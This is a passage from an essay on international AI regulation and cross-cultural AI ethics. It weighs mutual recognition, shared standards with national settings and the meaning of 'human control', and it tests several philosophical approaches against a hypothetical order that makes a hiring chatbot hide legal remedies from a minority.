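The AI Act allows for agreements under which foreign bodies could do the work of the EU's own inspectors. These might save a good deal of money for medical devices that contain AI and need an outside inspection. They would save the screening company almost nothing, because the Act already lets it assess its own tool, and New York City requires an independent auditor but not an American one. The company's problem is that the EU and New York require different evidence, and accepting each other's inspectors would not change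 that.

Countries can go further and accept one another's *rules*. Under an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, a shop in one country may generally sell goods that are lawful in the other. If Germany and Japan did the same for hiring tools, a tool that met Japanese law could be used in Munich, whatever German law said about career gaps. This would remove nearly all the extra work, but German applicants would be subject to value judgements their own legislature had not made. Governments are likely to accept this only where their rules are already similar. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Dragoş Tudorache, then a member of the European Parliament, believed countries would regulate AI differently but democratic countries' rules would have to work together.

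### A common standard with national settings

Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, both at Aalto University in Finland, propose a compromise in which a standard has a small core of shared values and settings that differ by country. They begin by comparing lists of values from three jurisdictions. The EU's list comes from its founding treaty and consists of dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The American list, which they take from earlier research, includes freedom, the rule of law, privacy, intellectual property and the opportunity to pursue one's dreams. China's list is the twelve core socialist values.

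Schwartz's theory of basic values helps explain why these lists could lead to different products. Pursuing one's dreams fits self-direction, equality fits universalism, and patriotism and harmony are closer to conformity and security. Schwartz places conformity and security opposite self-direction. An employer who values self-direction might want the screening tool to reward an applicant who challenged a manager, while one who values conformity might want it to penalize that applicant. The match is rough, since China's list also includes freedom and equality.

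Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas expect such differences to cause trouble if each region insists on its own values. AI depends on cross-border supply chains and data flows, and separate standards would divide the market. It would also be unclear whose values apply when a European organisation uses an AI service that runs in China or the United States. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas do not want the EU to solve this by exporting its values, and they think some variety is good for innovation.

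One proposed solution starts with a minimum that every country accepts. Each country then uses its own subset of the standard, and the system tells the user which subset is active, much as a mobile phone works abroad by roaming on a local network. National annexes could connect parts of the standard to local law, as annexes to European standards do by showing which legal requirements each part covers. The company selling the system could also change its settings after the sale. An inspector would check either that the system achieved a required outcome, such as respect for dignity, or that its makers had carried out required tasks, such as recording whom it affects and what those people value.

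For the screening tool, the common core might require the company to log every score, report results by group and let a recruiter overrule the ranking. The settings could cover which groups to compare, how long to keep logs and whether a career gap may affect the score. An employer in Munich would select the German settings and one in Osaka the Japanese. The tool should show the selected settings to applicants as well as recruiters, because "telling the user" would inform only the recruiter, although the applicant has the most at stake.

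The weakest part of the proposal is the shared core. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas suggest starting with freedom, the rule of law and democracy, but democracy does not appear in the American column of their own table. Americans value democracy, so the omission mainly shows how much the list depends on who compiles it. Freedom and the rule of law appear in all three columns but mean different things. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas interpret freedom as movement, extend it from people to information, and suggest that AI services should be as portable as a phone connection. China also lists freedom, but its Data Security Law would bar the company from sending an applicant's records from Shanghai to an American court without permission.

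Settings also fail when two rules apply to the same act, as with the applicant whose logs must be deleted after 30 days under one country's law and kept for 365 under another's. Any setting the company chooses will break one of the laws. The standard could specify how to comply with each law, but only governments can decide which one takes priority. They could agree, for example, to apply the law of the place where the job is located. Such an agreement could be quite short, and neither country would have to change its view of privacy.

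### What "human control" requires

In November 2026, British, American and Chinese leaders all endorsed some form of human control over AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

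Earlier that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

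Governments would have to specify who must control what, and when, to turn "human control" into a duty. Three employers could each use a tool to screen 1,000 job applications and truthfully say that a human was in control, but mean different things. The first might mean that it can switch the tool off. The second might mean that a recruiter has to approve the shortlist, which could take a minute. The third might mean that a recruiter has to read every application, which at five minutes each would take 83 hours and remove most of the reason for buying the tool.

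Countries that endorse human control of AI could have different people in mind. A recruiter who can overrule an AI's ranking of applicants has some control over AI, and so does a ministry that can order a company to change its chatbot's answers. A government could therefore sincerely endorse human control because it wants more power over AI companies or because it wants to protect their users.

The three governments' statements create no common duty for hiring. They seem to agree at most that a person should take part in military decisions made with AI, and this depends on Bessent's account of an unwritten agreement. UNESCO's members had already agreed in 2021 that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Their agreement also lets humans choose to give up control in limited contexts, so an employer whose AI tool automatically rejects applicants might still comply.

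A narrower promise can be more useful. In November 2024, according to the White House, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement named a particular decision, so it is fairly clear what would break it, even though it was not a treaty. The Manchester Compact could likewise name the decisions it covers and the incidents that companies must report. If it only repeats the principle, every government can sign it without changing what it does.

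### Whether agreement favours the weakest rule

Critics of international agreements worry that countries will agree only on what the least willing government accepts. Whether this harms applicants depends on how the agreement treats stricter national rules.

Suppose one country requires a company to test its tool on the records of at least 200 applicants from each minority, a second requires 100, and a third has no requirement. The most they can agree on is 50. If the agreement sets a minimum, the first two countries keep their rules and the third has to require 50. If it replaces national rules, the requirement falls to 50 in the first two countries and applicants there lose protection. If the countries instead recognise one another's rules, the company can comply with the third country's law and sell the tool in all three without testing it on any minority records.

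The objection is therefore strong against mutual recognition of rules and against agreements that forbid stricter laws, but weaker against a minimum standard. A minimum can still do some harm. Employers could cite it and ask why their own country demands four times as much, and a government that wanted to attract AI companies might lower its requirements.

### Countries that are absent

Many countries have little say in what international AI agreements contain. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries, all of them rich, took part in every one, and 118 countries took part in none. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, and none of them was African.

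Formal membership is much broader in the standards bodies. ISO has members from about 170 countries, but voting on a finished draft gives a country much less influence than sending experts to the meetings to help write it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, add that the technical nature of the work tends to exclude the public and other non-experts. A poorer country may have few AI specialists, and its government may prefer to keep them at home.

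A country's absence from the drafting of a standard can affect what the standard covers. If the list of groups to test left out caste, a company in India could hold a certificate for a tool that gives lower scores to lower-caste applicants. National settings would help only if the standard let a country add groups missing from the list.

Organisations with more member countries usually produce less binding texts. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a workshop where participants favoured voluntary frameworks to make AI systems work across borders while respecting national sovereignty. China has proposed an action plan centred on the UN. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Matures* (2025) says the plan includes work on standards and help for countries that lack expertise. This could give poorer countries more influence, though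 a country that depends on China for training and equipment may find it harder to oppose Chinese proposals. In the G20, where Britain will seek its compact, most African countries share the African Union's single seat.

Waiting until every country can take part equally would also be harmful, because companies already sell AI applications in countries that have no rules for them. A reasonable compromise would be for richer countries to pay for experts from other countries to attend, and to review a standard after a few years of use in the countries that were absent.

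### The costs and benefits of different rules

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* that competing standards and regulations burden companies and may lock them into whichever system they adopt first. Tech Policy Press cites an estimate from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that compatible rules could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. However, more trade in hiring tools would not necessarily make hiring fairer.

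Some complaints about fragmentation are also exaggerated. Tech Policy Press suggests that a health care algorithm that follows strict EU data rules might violate American state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data. A company can obey both because the state laws don't require the broader collection, though it may lose an advantage over less restricted competitors.

The savings can still be large for a small company. Suppose ten countries each require a separate bias report that costs €40,000, or €400,000 in total. If they all accepted one set of measurements costing €60,000, and each charged €5,000 to compare the results with its own limit on gaps between groups, the company would pay €110,000. No country would have to change its limit.

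Uniform rules also have drawbacks. INSEAD Knowledge's *Without Shared Values and Goals, Tech Regulations Won't Work* questions whether harmonising technology rules is always desirable or realistic, and notes that countries now restrict one another's innovations. A mistaken rule does more damage if every country adopts it, and Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas warn that standards set early in a technology's life can be hard to reverse. Nobody yet knows whether carers benefit more from New York's published ratios or from South Korea's right to an explanation, but researchers may be able to find out if both remain in force.

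This argument for competition depends on governments competing to protect people well. Schiff describes something closer to a regulatory arms race, in which governments want to lead and export their values, and companies want to avoid strict rules. A company can often choose where to do business, but a job applicant in Osaka cannot make a Tokyo employer follow Korean law. Competition helps applicants mainly when voters and courts can see that another country's rule works better and demand the same rule.

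Common measurements would make that comparison much easier, so they fit well with competition between rules. Laux and colleagues propose a similar approach for the EU called "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting but leave more ethical decisions to the people affected locally. Countries taking this approach would probably agree on what companies must reveal before agreeing on what counts as fair. France could not easily supply figures by ethnic origin, but it could contribute results from tests with paired names, which other countries could also run.

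## Which differences should be allowed

Common measurements would let a government compare its rules with other countries' rules, but it could still defend an unusual rule as part of its culture. Other governments, and any company that does business there, would then have to decide whether the rule deserves respect. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide, which mostly agree about easy cases, such as a rejection letter that is blunt in Germany and apologetic in Japan. A harder case is therefore more useful for comparing them.

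Suppose the screening company adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. One government orders the company to keep the chatbot from telling anyone who writes in a minority's language how to challenge a rejection as discriminatory. People who write in the majority's language get the full answer. The government says that lawsuits between the two communities have led to riots, and that the minority's elders customarily settle disputes in private. The elders support the order. Some younger members of the minority, who learned of the order from relatives abroad, oppose it.

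### Human rights as a minimum

One approach lets countries differ as long as they respect human rights, which everyone has by being human. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) recommend this for AI in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They point out that research on AI ethics comes largely from Western institutions, and that its values can shape products worldwide before the people affected can dispute them. Human rights would give developers an openly stated set of values that many cultures already recognise.

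The main text is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose 30 articles the United Nations adopted in 1948. The best argument for relying on it is that a wide range of people helped to write it and have used it since. The drafting committee included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and even more countries contributed to two covenants in 1966. Indigenous movements and the protesters of the Arab Spring have claimed these rights. Chatham House, a British research institute, adds that the agreement took worldwide consultation and political compromise, and sees no evidence that governments would find it easier to agree on AI ethics from scratch.

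The way governments defend themselves is also evidence that cultures agree on some rights. According to Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing seldom admit it, and those that do seldom try to justify it on cultural grounds. Cultures disagree more about other rights, though often only about which to put first.

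This approach would forbid the chatbot order. The Declaration's right to freedom of expression includes the right to receive information. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights lets a government restrict information to protect public order, but only when necessary, and forbids discrimination by language. Riots might justify a temporary limit on inflammatory messages, but hardly a rule that hides a legal remedy from one group. The company could not simply blame the government either, because under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should identify and prevent risks to people's rights. The chatbot could still mention the elders as an alternative to a lawsuit.

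Critics object that human rights are Western values presented as universal. Western governments have sometimes invoked them selectively, and most of Africa was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the Universal Declaration. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept much of this history, but reply that anti-colonial movements used the same rights against Western powers, and that people from poorer countries helped build the institutions that enforce them. They also borrow the political scientist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which treats the Declaration as a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose to people's dignity in every culture. This is a good reply, because an idea's origin does not determine whether it is right, and minorities need protection from modern states wherever the idea of rights began.

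Another weakness is that rights leave many ordinary questions open. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Declaration cannot replace ethics. The Declaration's central concept, dignity, has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, and *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* notes that cultures interpret it differently. People have appealed to dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. Prabhakaran and colleagues claim only that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI, not that it is sufficient. The approach deals more easily with the chatbot order than with the penalty for career gaps, because the Declaration forbids discrimination but leaves unclear whether the penalty counts as discrimination.

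### Confucian and Ubuntu accounts of the person

Some philosophers question whether ethics should start with individuals and their rights. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, who defend a Confucian "role ethics", argue that a person consists of their relationships, such as being someone's daughter, teacher or neighbour. They hold that there is no self separate from these roles, and that people become good by living them well. On this view, two brothers have already lost something important if they settle a quarrel by citing their rights.

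Confucians disagree about what this implies for rights. The Hong Kong political philosopher Joseph Chan thinks people should normally rely on relationships of care and mutual duty, with rights as a fallback when those relationships break down. An applicant rejected by a stranger's software has no such relationship to rely on, so Chan's view seems to support a right to challenge the decision.

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other people." The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti developed a related African view that people acquire personhood gradually, as they take on obligations to their community. Sabelo Mhlambi, who has applied Ubuntu to AI, argues that technologists have wrongly treated rationality as the mark of a person, and that AI should instead support people's relationships. *Whose responsibility?*, a review of African work on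 responsible AI, reports that many scholars find that global frameworks omit or marginalise Ubuntu, as well as Ujamaa, an ideal of cooperative economics, and Umunna, which centres on family and social ties. These scholars argue that the frameworks present fairness and privacy as universal but usually define them in terms of Western individualism.

A company can have more duties under these accounts than under human rights. A Confucian would say that an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent fulfilled one of a person's most important duties, so a tool that deducts points for those years penalises good character. A human rights lawyer would first have to show that the penalty discriminates against a protected group. An advocate of Ubuntu might also ask what happens to a town when every employer there ranks its residents against one another.

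The main danger is that whoever leads a community will claim to speak for all its relationships. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye criticised Menkiti on similar grounds, arguing that a community shapes its members without wholly defining them, so they keep some rights against it. Both traditions can also support dissent. The Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that a son must object when his father is about to do wrong. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who did much to make Ubuntu known abroad, spent decades opposing a South African government that gave people different rights by race.

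These traditions support the chatbot order less than one might expect. In them, the elders' mediation has real value that a lawyer might miss, but they give no obvious reason to keep young people ignorant of the alternative. A government that treats one community as less entitled to the truth also damages its relationship with that community.

### Cultural relativism

The government might reply that outsiders have no standing to judge. This is a conclusion people often draw from *cultural relativism*, but three different claims go by that name:

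- Cultures have different moral beliefs.
- Moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a culture.
- Nobody should criticise another culture's morality.

Surveys support the claim that moral beliefs differ between cultures, at least on subjects such as homosexuality. In *Is Information Ethics Culturally Relative?*, Brey (2007) compares Western and non-Western attitudes to privacy, freedom of information and intellectual property, and treats as a separate question whether moral claims need different justifications in different cultures. Keeping these questions separate is important because people can disagree without every side being right, as they once did about whether the Earth moves.

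Some apparent moral disagreements are also only differences in how people express the same value. *Glocalization of bioethics* recounts the philosopher James Rachels's example of two peoples, one of whom ate their dead while the other buried them. When asked why, both said they were showing respect. This one example cannot show that all moral disagreements are of this kind.

Even if moral judgements were true only relative to a culture, that would not rule out criticising other cultures. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, points out that relativists contradict themselves if they demand tolerance from everyone while denying that any norm applies to everyone. They can avoid the contradiction by calling tolerance a value of their own culture, but then they have no argument against a culture that values criticising its neighbours.

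Relativism is most persuasive as a warning against arrogance. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes how colonial powers forced their customs on other peoples, sometimes because they believed their own culture or race was superior. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the UN that a declaration of rights might express only Western values, although in 1999 it adopted its own declaration in support of human rights. Software designers can also mistake their own values for universal ones. Ess describes a 1998 study of information systems for three Aboriginal peoples in Australia, the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima. The designers assumed that information should be open to all, but these communities restricted who could know certain things and forbade speaking the names of the dead, so withholding information could be a way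 of respecting people.

The government could cite that study to defend its chatbot order. But the Aboriginal communities were protecting their own knowledge, whereas the government is hiding the country's public law from people who are subject to it.

Relativism would permit the order if it fits the local culture, so the outcome depends on whose culture counts. The order may be right by the majority's standards but an imposition by the minority's, and the minority's younger members may have standards of their own. A relativist can answer that each group's values apply to that group, but then the state has no clear authority over the minority, nor the elders over the young. If the relativist keeps dividing groups until the members of each one agree, some groups will contain one person, and culture will no longer explain why their standards differ.

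### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warns that people with bad motives can use culture to escape ethical demands. They may claim that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. The government in the example could do both by saying that the minority has no tradition of lawsuits and that it values harmony.

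The legal scholar Cao similarly argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that there should be no exceptions to human rights for the many practices that deny women freedom and equality but are defended as tradition. If a screening tool gave married women low scores because the local custom is for them to stay at home, that custom would not justify the scores.

Wong argues that supporters of the human rights approach to AI have mostly neglected culture, which leaves their theory incomplete and may make it hard to apply outside the West. A chatbot that recited the Declaration to a minority applicant in legal language, without mentioning the elders, would probably help less than one that took into account how the community handles disputes. Culture would then affect how the company protects the applicant's right to a remedy, but the applicant would have that right regardless of culture.

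### Ethical pluralism

Charles Ess, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, tries to avoid both relativism and a single morality for everyone through *ethical pluralism*, the view that several cultures can share a norm and apply it differently. Ess calls this version "pros hen", Greek for "towards one", after Aristotle's observation about the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it helps produce health, and an appetite because it is a sign of health. The word's meaning differs between the two cases, but both meanings refer to health.

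Privacy is Ess's main example. Germans and Americans generally treat it as good for the individual, while people in China and Thailand have traditionally protected the privacy of a family or group. Some Buddhists regard the individual self as an illusion, so they would have little reason to value privacy for the self's sake. Ess nevertheless interprets these practices as pointing towards one norm. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports more recent interviews that fit this pattern. Participants described privacy as collective and relational, and fairness as a matter of equity and structural justice.

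The approach has worked in practice. The committee of 20 that wrote the Association of Internet Researchers' first ethical guidelines, adopted in 2002, included members from Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. One problem was that Norway restricted recording people in public much more tightly than the United States did. The committee did not have to declare either country wrong, because both countries' rules depended on what people in public places expected. This is a modest success, since Norway and the United States have much in common.

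Deciding whether a practice really applies a shared norm takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronēsis* and thought people could acquire only through experience. In the chatbot case, the shared norm might be that people who are wronged should be able to get a remedy. Mediation by elders could be one legitimate way to apply it. But an employer from the majority does not have to listen to the minority's elders, so the order may leave applicants with no remedy. A pluralist could let the chatbot suggest the elders first but would probably object to hiding the courts.

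An earlier paper, *What Should We Share?* (Wong, 2009), argues that this kind of theory, "shared norms, different interpretations", is too loose to rule out relativism. Unless someone specifies what counts as a legitimate point of reference, people can use almost any fact to defend contradictory versions of a norm. For example, the government could say that silence about lawsuits is its own way of righting wrongs because it prevents riots.

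Ess replies that people misuse every moral theory. Armies have cited just war theory to excuse killing civilians, and that does not make the theory false. Ess adds that practical judgement can correct its own mistakes, but concedes that pluralism will not resolve every conflict and that sometimes one has to take a stand. The stand Ess takes starts from human freedom, including the right to contest and disobey. This concession is sensible, but it makes pluralism depend on something much like a human rights minimum to rule out the worst cases. Self-correction also requires people to hear about mistakes, and the order makes complaints less likely.

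### Overlapping consensus

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under the same principles of justice. He answered that each group might accept those principles for its own reasons, an agreement he called an *overlapping consensus*. This differs from Ess's account, in which people share a norm but apply it differently. For example, a Western liberal may defend privacy because it protects personal autonomy, while the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom defends it on Buddhist grounds, as protection against human failings such as greed for power. Both could support a rule against selling applicants' data.

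Rawls developed the idea for citizens of a single democracy. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has applied it to choosing values for AI systems that people use around the world. Gabriel argues that developers need a fair way to choose, and that one promising method is to look for ideals that different belief systems already support. Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Gabriel, think human rights are a good candidate because they have some support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

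This method is attractive because people can agree on how to treat one another without first agreeing on why people matter. The Declaration is a fair example. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's study of human rights, recalled that people of opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights provided nobody asked them why.

Ess thinks Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus supports only a *modus vivendi*, in which groups live side by side with little real contact. But Rawls sharply distinguished a modus vivendi, which each side keeps to because it is too weak to get its way, from an overlapping consensus, which each side would keep to even if it became stronger, because its own morality supports it. If a government let the chatbot give the minority full answers only because it feared riots, that would be a modus vivendi, and the government might change the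 chatbot once it had enough police to control them.

The verdict on the chatbot order depends on whether people of every outlook in the country could accept a rule that lets a government hide legal remedies from one group. Liberals would reject it, and many Confucians and Muslims could find reasons in their own traditions to do the same. If so, the consensus forbids the order. But the government's supporters may accept the rule, and then a Rawlsian has to say either that there is no consensus or that the government's view is too unreasonable to count. Excluding that view requires a standard that does not come from the consensus.

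Wong also objects that traditions are divided internally. Confucianism has several schools, and Chinese culture also includes Daoism and Buddhism, so one part of a culture may justify a norm that another part rejects. There may therefore be no shared norm. This is true, but it shows only that agreement could fail. A consensus requires only that enough Confucians can sincerely accept a rule, not that every Confucian text supports it. Wong proposes looking for shared values instead, such as human flourishing, but people disagree about what flourishing is at least as much as about privacy.

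### Coeckelbergh on a global ethics of AI

All these approaches assume that somebody wants to find common ground. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), the Viennese philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is less confident of that. Like Ess, he wants a middle way between relativism and a fixed universal code, and thinks people should find shared principles through continuing dialogue. Those principles could include human rights without being limited to them. But nationalism and war make this dialogue difficult, and governments that see AI as a race may treat cultural differences as obstacles or weapons.

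Coeckelbergh therefore suggests adding an argument from self-interest, in the spirit of Thomas Hobbes. States that distrust one another could still accept a few minimal rules for AI, because unrestrained competition would leave all of them worse off. This argument might work well for AI in weapons, where each state has something to fear from the others. It would do little about the chatbot order, which harms a minority inside one country but does not harm other governments. Wong similarly argues that a government that ignores any practical argument can be called imprudent, but not unjust.

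Coeckelbergh also objects to putting only humans at the centre. Some indigenous peoples of the Amazon emphasise harmony with the natural world over control of it, and an ethics that counted only human interests would leave out AI's effects on animals and ecosystems. If that is right, "human-centric" is a contested value and cannot serve as a neutral standard between cultures. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that humans are not all that matters, but think AI researchers should currently pay more attention to how their systems harm people.

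### Against copying the values people hold

Developers could try to avoid these arguments by training a model on whatever values surveys find. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset built from international values surveys, comes close to this. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes generated text defending that position. *PLURAL* leaves other researchers to decide what to do about controversial values.

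Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject this as a goal for AI. They argue that the values people act on often produce corruption and other failures that the same people say they want to escape. They propose instead that every AI system should meet a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, systems should adapt freely to local language and manners, and to reasonable differences such as how much weight to give the family. In their view, a career adviser that assumed everyone was an individualist would be incompetent.

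Kazeev and Phan worry, for example, that an AI adapted to local hiring would help keep *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get a job, going. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people told the World Values Survey that getting a job this way was common. The worry is reasonable, but the figure measures how common people think *wasta* is, and many of them may hate it. Their figures on bribery are better evidence about values. Fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

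They also consider the objection that their minimum is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They accept that it comes from a tradition, but answer that people can check accuracy against reality and competence against results, whereas they can check a claim about popular values only by asking the population. This distinction is useful, but it does not settle whether accuracy should outrank harmony when the two conflict, which is still a value judgement.

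Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require falsehood. They expect developers to obey the first kind, but to interpret it as narrowly as possible and tell users that something is missing, much as OpenAI promises for ChatGPT. If the law requires a false statement and does not permit silence, no answer meets the minimum, and the developer must either break its principles or leave the country. The company could therefore obey the chatbot order if the chatbot told minority applicants that the law prevented a full answer, but the chatbot could not tell them that no remedy exists.

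Their idea of lawfulness counts against the order to some extent, because it includes applying rules impersonally and without arbitrary power. But they don't conclude from this that developers should disobey. A human rights minimum is stricter here, since the minority still gets less information than everyone else even with an honest notice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests a minimum closer to human rights, consisting of values that are at least compatible with liberty and pluralism.

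### Where the views part

The approaches differ less over the chatbot order than their premises suggest. Only relativism clearly could permit it, and only if the government or the elders define the culture. Kazeev and Phan would tolerate it with a warning to users. The approaches disagree more deeply about whether some values are valid everywhere, who speaks for a culture, and whether dissenters have a claim against it.

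Supporters of human rights hold that some values apply everywhere, whatever a government or a majority believes, and relativists deny this. Ess relies on such values when pluralism cannot resolve a disagreement. Rawls's method partly avoids the issue, because people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about whether it is universally true. This makes the method attractive for international standards, but it does little for a minority whose government refuses to agree to the rule.

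The state, the elders, most of the members, or each member individually could claim to speak for the minority in the example. Human rights law protects cultures as well as individuals, and *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) examines what cultural rights imply for AI. But the 1966 covenant gives the right to enjoy a minority culture to the people who belong to it. The elders can invoke that right to keep their mediation, and a younger member can decline mediation.

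The greatest weakness of relativism is how it judges dissenters. If a culture's accepted beliefs determine what is right within it, anyone who opposes them, such as an early opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society, is wrong until enough people change their minds. A relativist can reply that reformers often appeal to their culture's deeper values, as a Confucian son does when he objects to his father's conduct. But a dissenter who rejects those deeper values as well would still be wrong under relativism.

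### What evidence can settle

Much of the dispute about the chatbot order is factual, and the government should have to support its claims with evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits cause riots | Compare districts and years with more and fewer lawsuits | How much risk justifies hiding a remedy |
| Private settlement is an old custom | Historical records and interviews | Whether an old custom deserves respect |
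| The elders speak for the minority | How members choose them, and private surveys | Whether a majority can bind those who disagree |
| Mediation gives applicants a remedy | How often employers accept the elders' decisions | What counts as an adequate remedy |
| Some values are valid everywhere | How widely people accept them | Whether the values are right |

Evidence can weaken a moral argument without settling the moral question. If historians found that the minority had often gone to court before the order, the appeal to custom would fail. If everyone accepted a right to information, agreement would be much easier, but this wouldn't show that the right is justified, because people have agreed on terrible things before.

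The order also makes some of this evidence harder to gather. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 members of the minority, and 800 say they are content with the elders' mediation. Only 100 of the 1,000 know that they could go to court, and only 40 of those 100 are content. The people who know may be unusual, perhaps because some of them looked for a lawyer after the elders failed them. To learn whether the others would change their minds if they knew, the researchers would have to tell a random sample about the courts and ask again, but the order exists to stop people from learning about them. A government that believed its minority preferred the elders could let the chatbot describe both routes and count how many applicants chose each.
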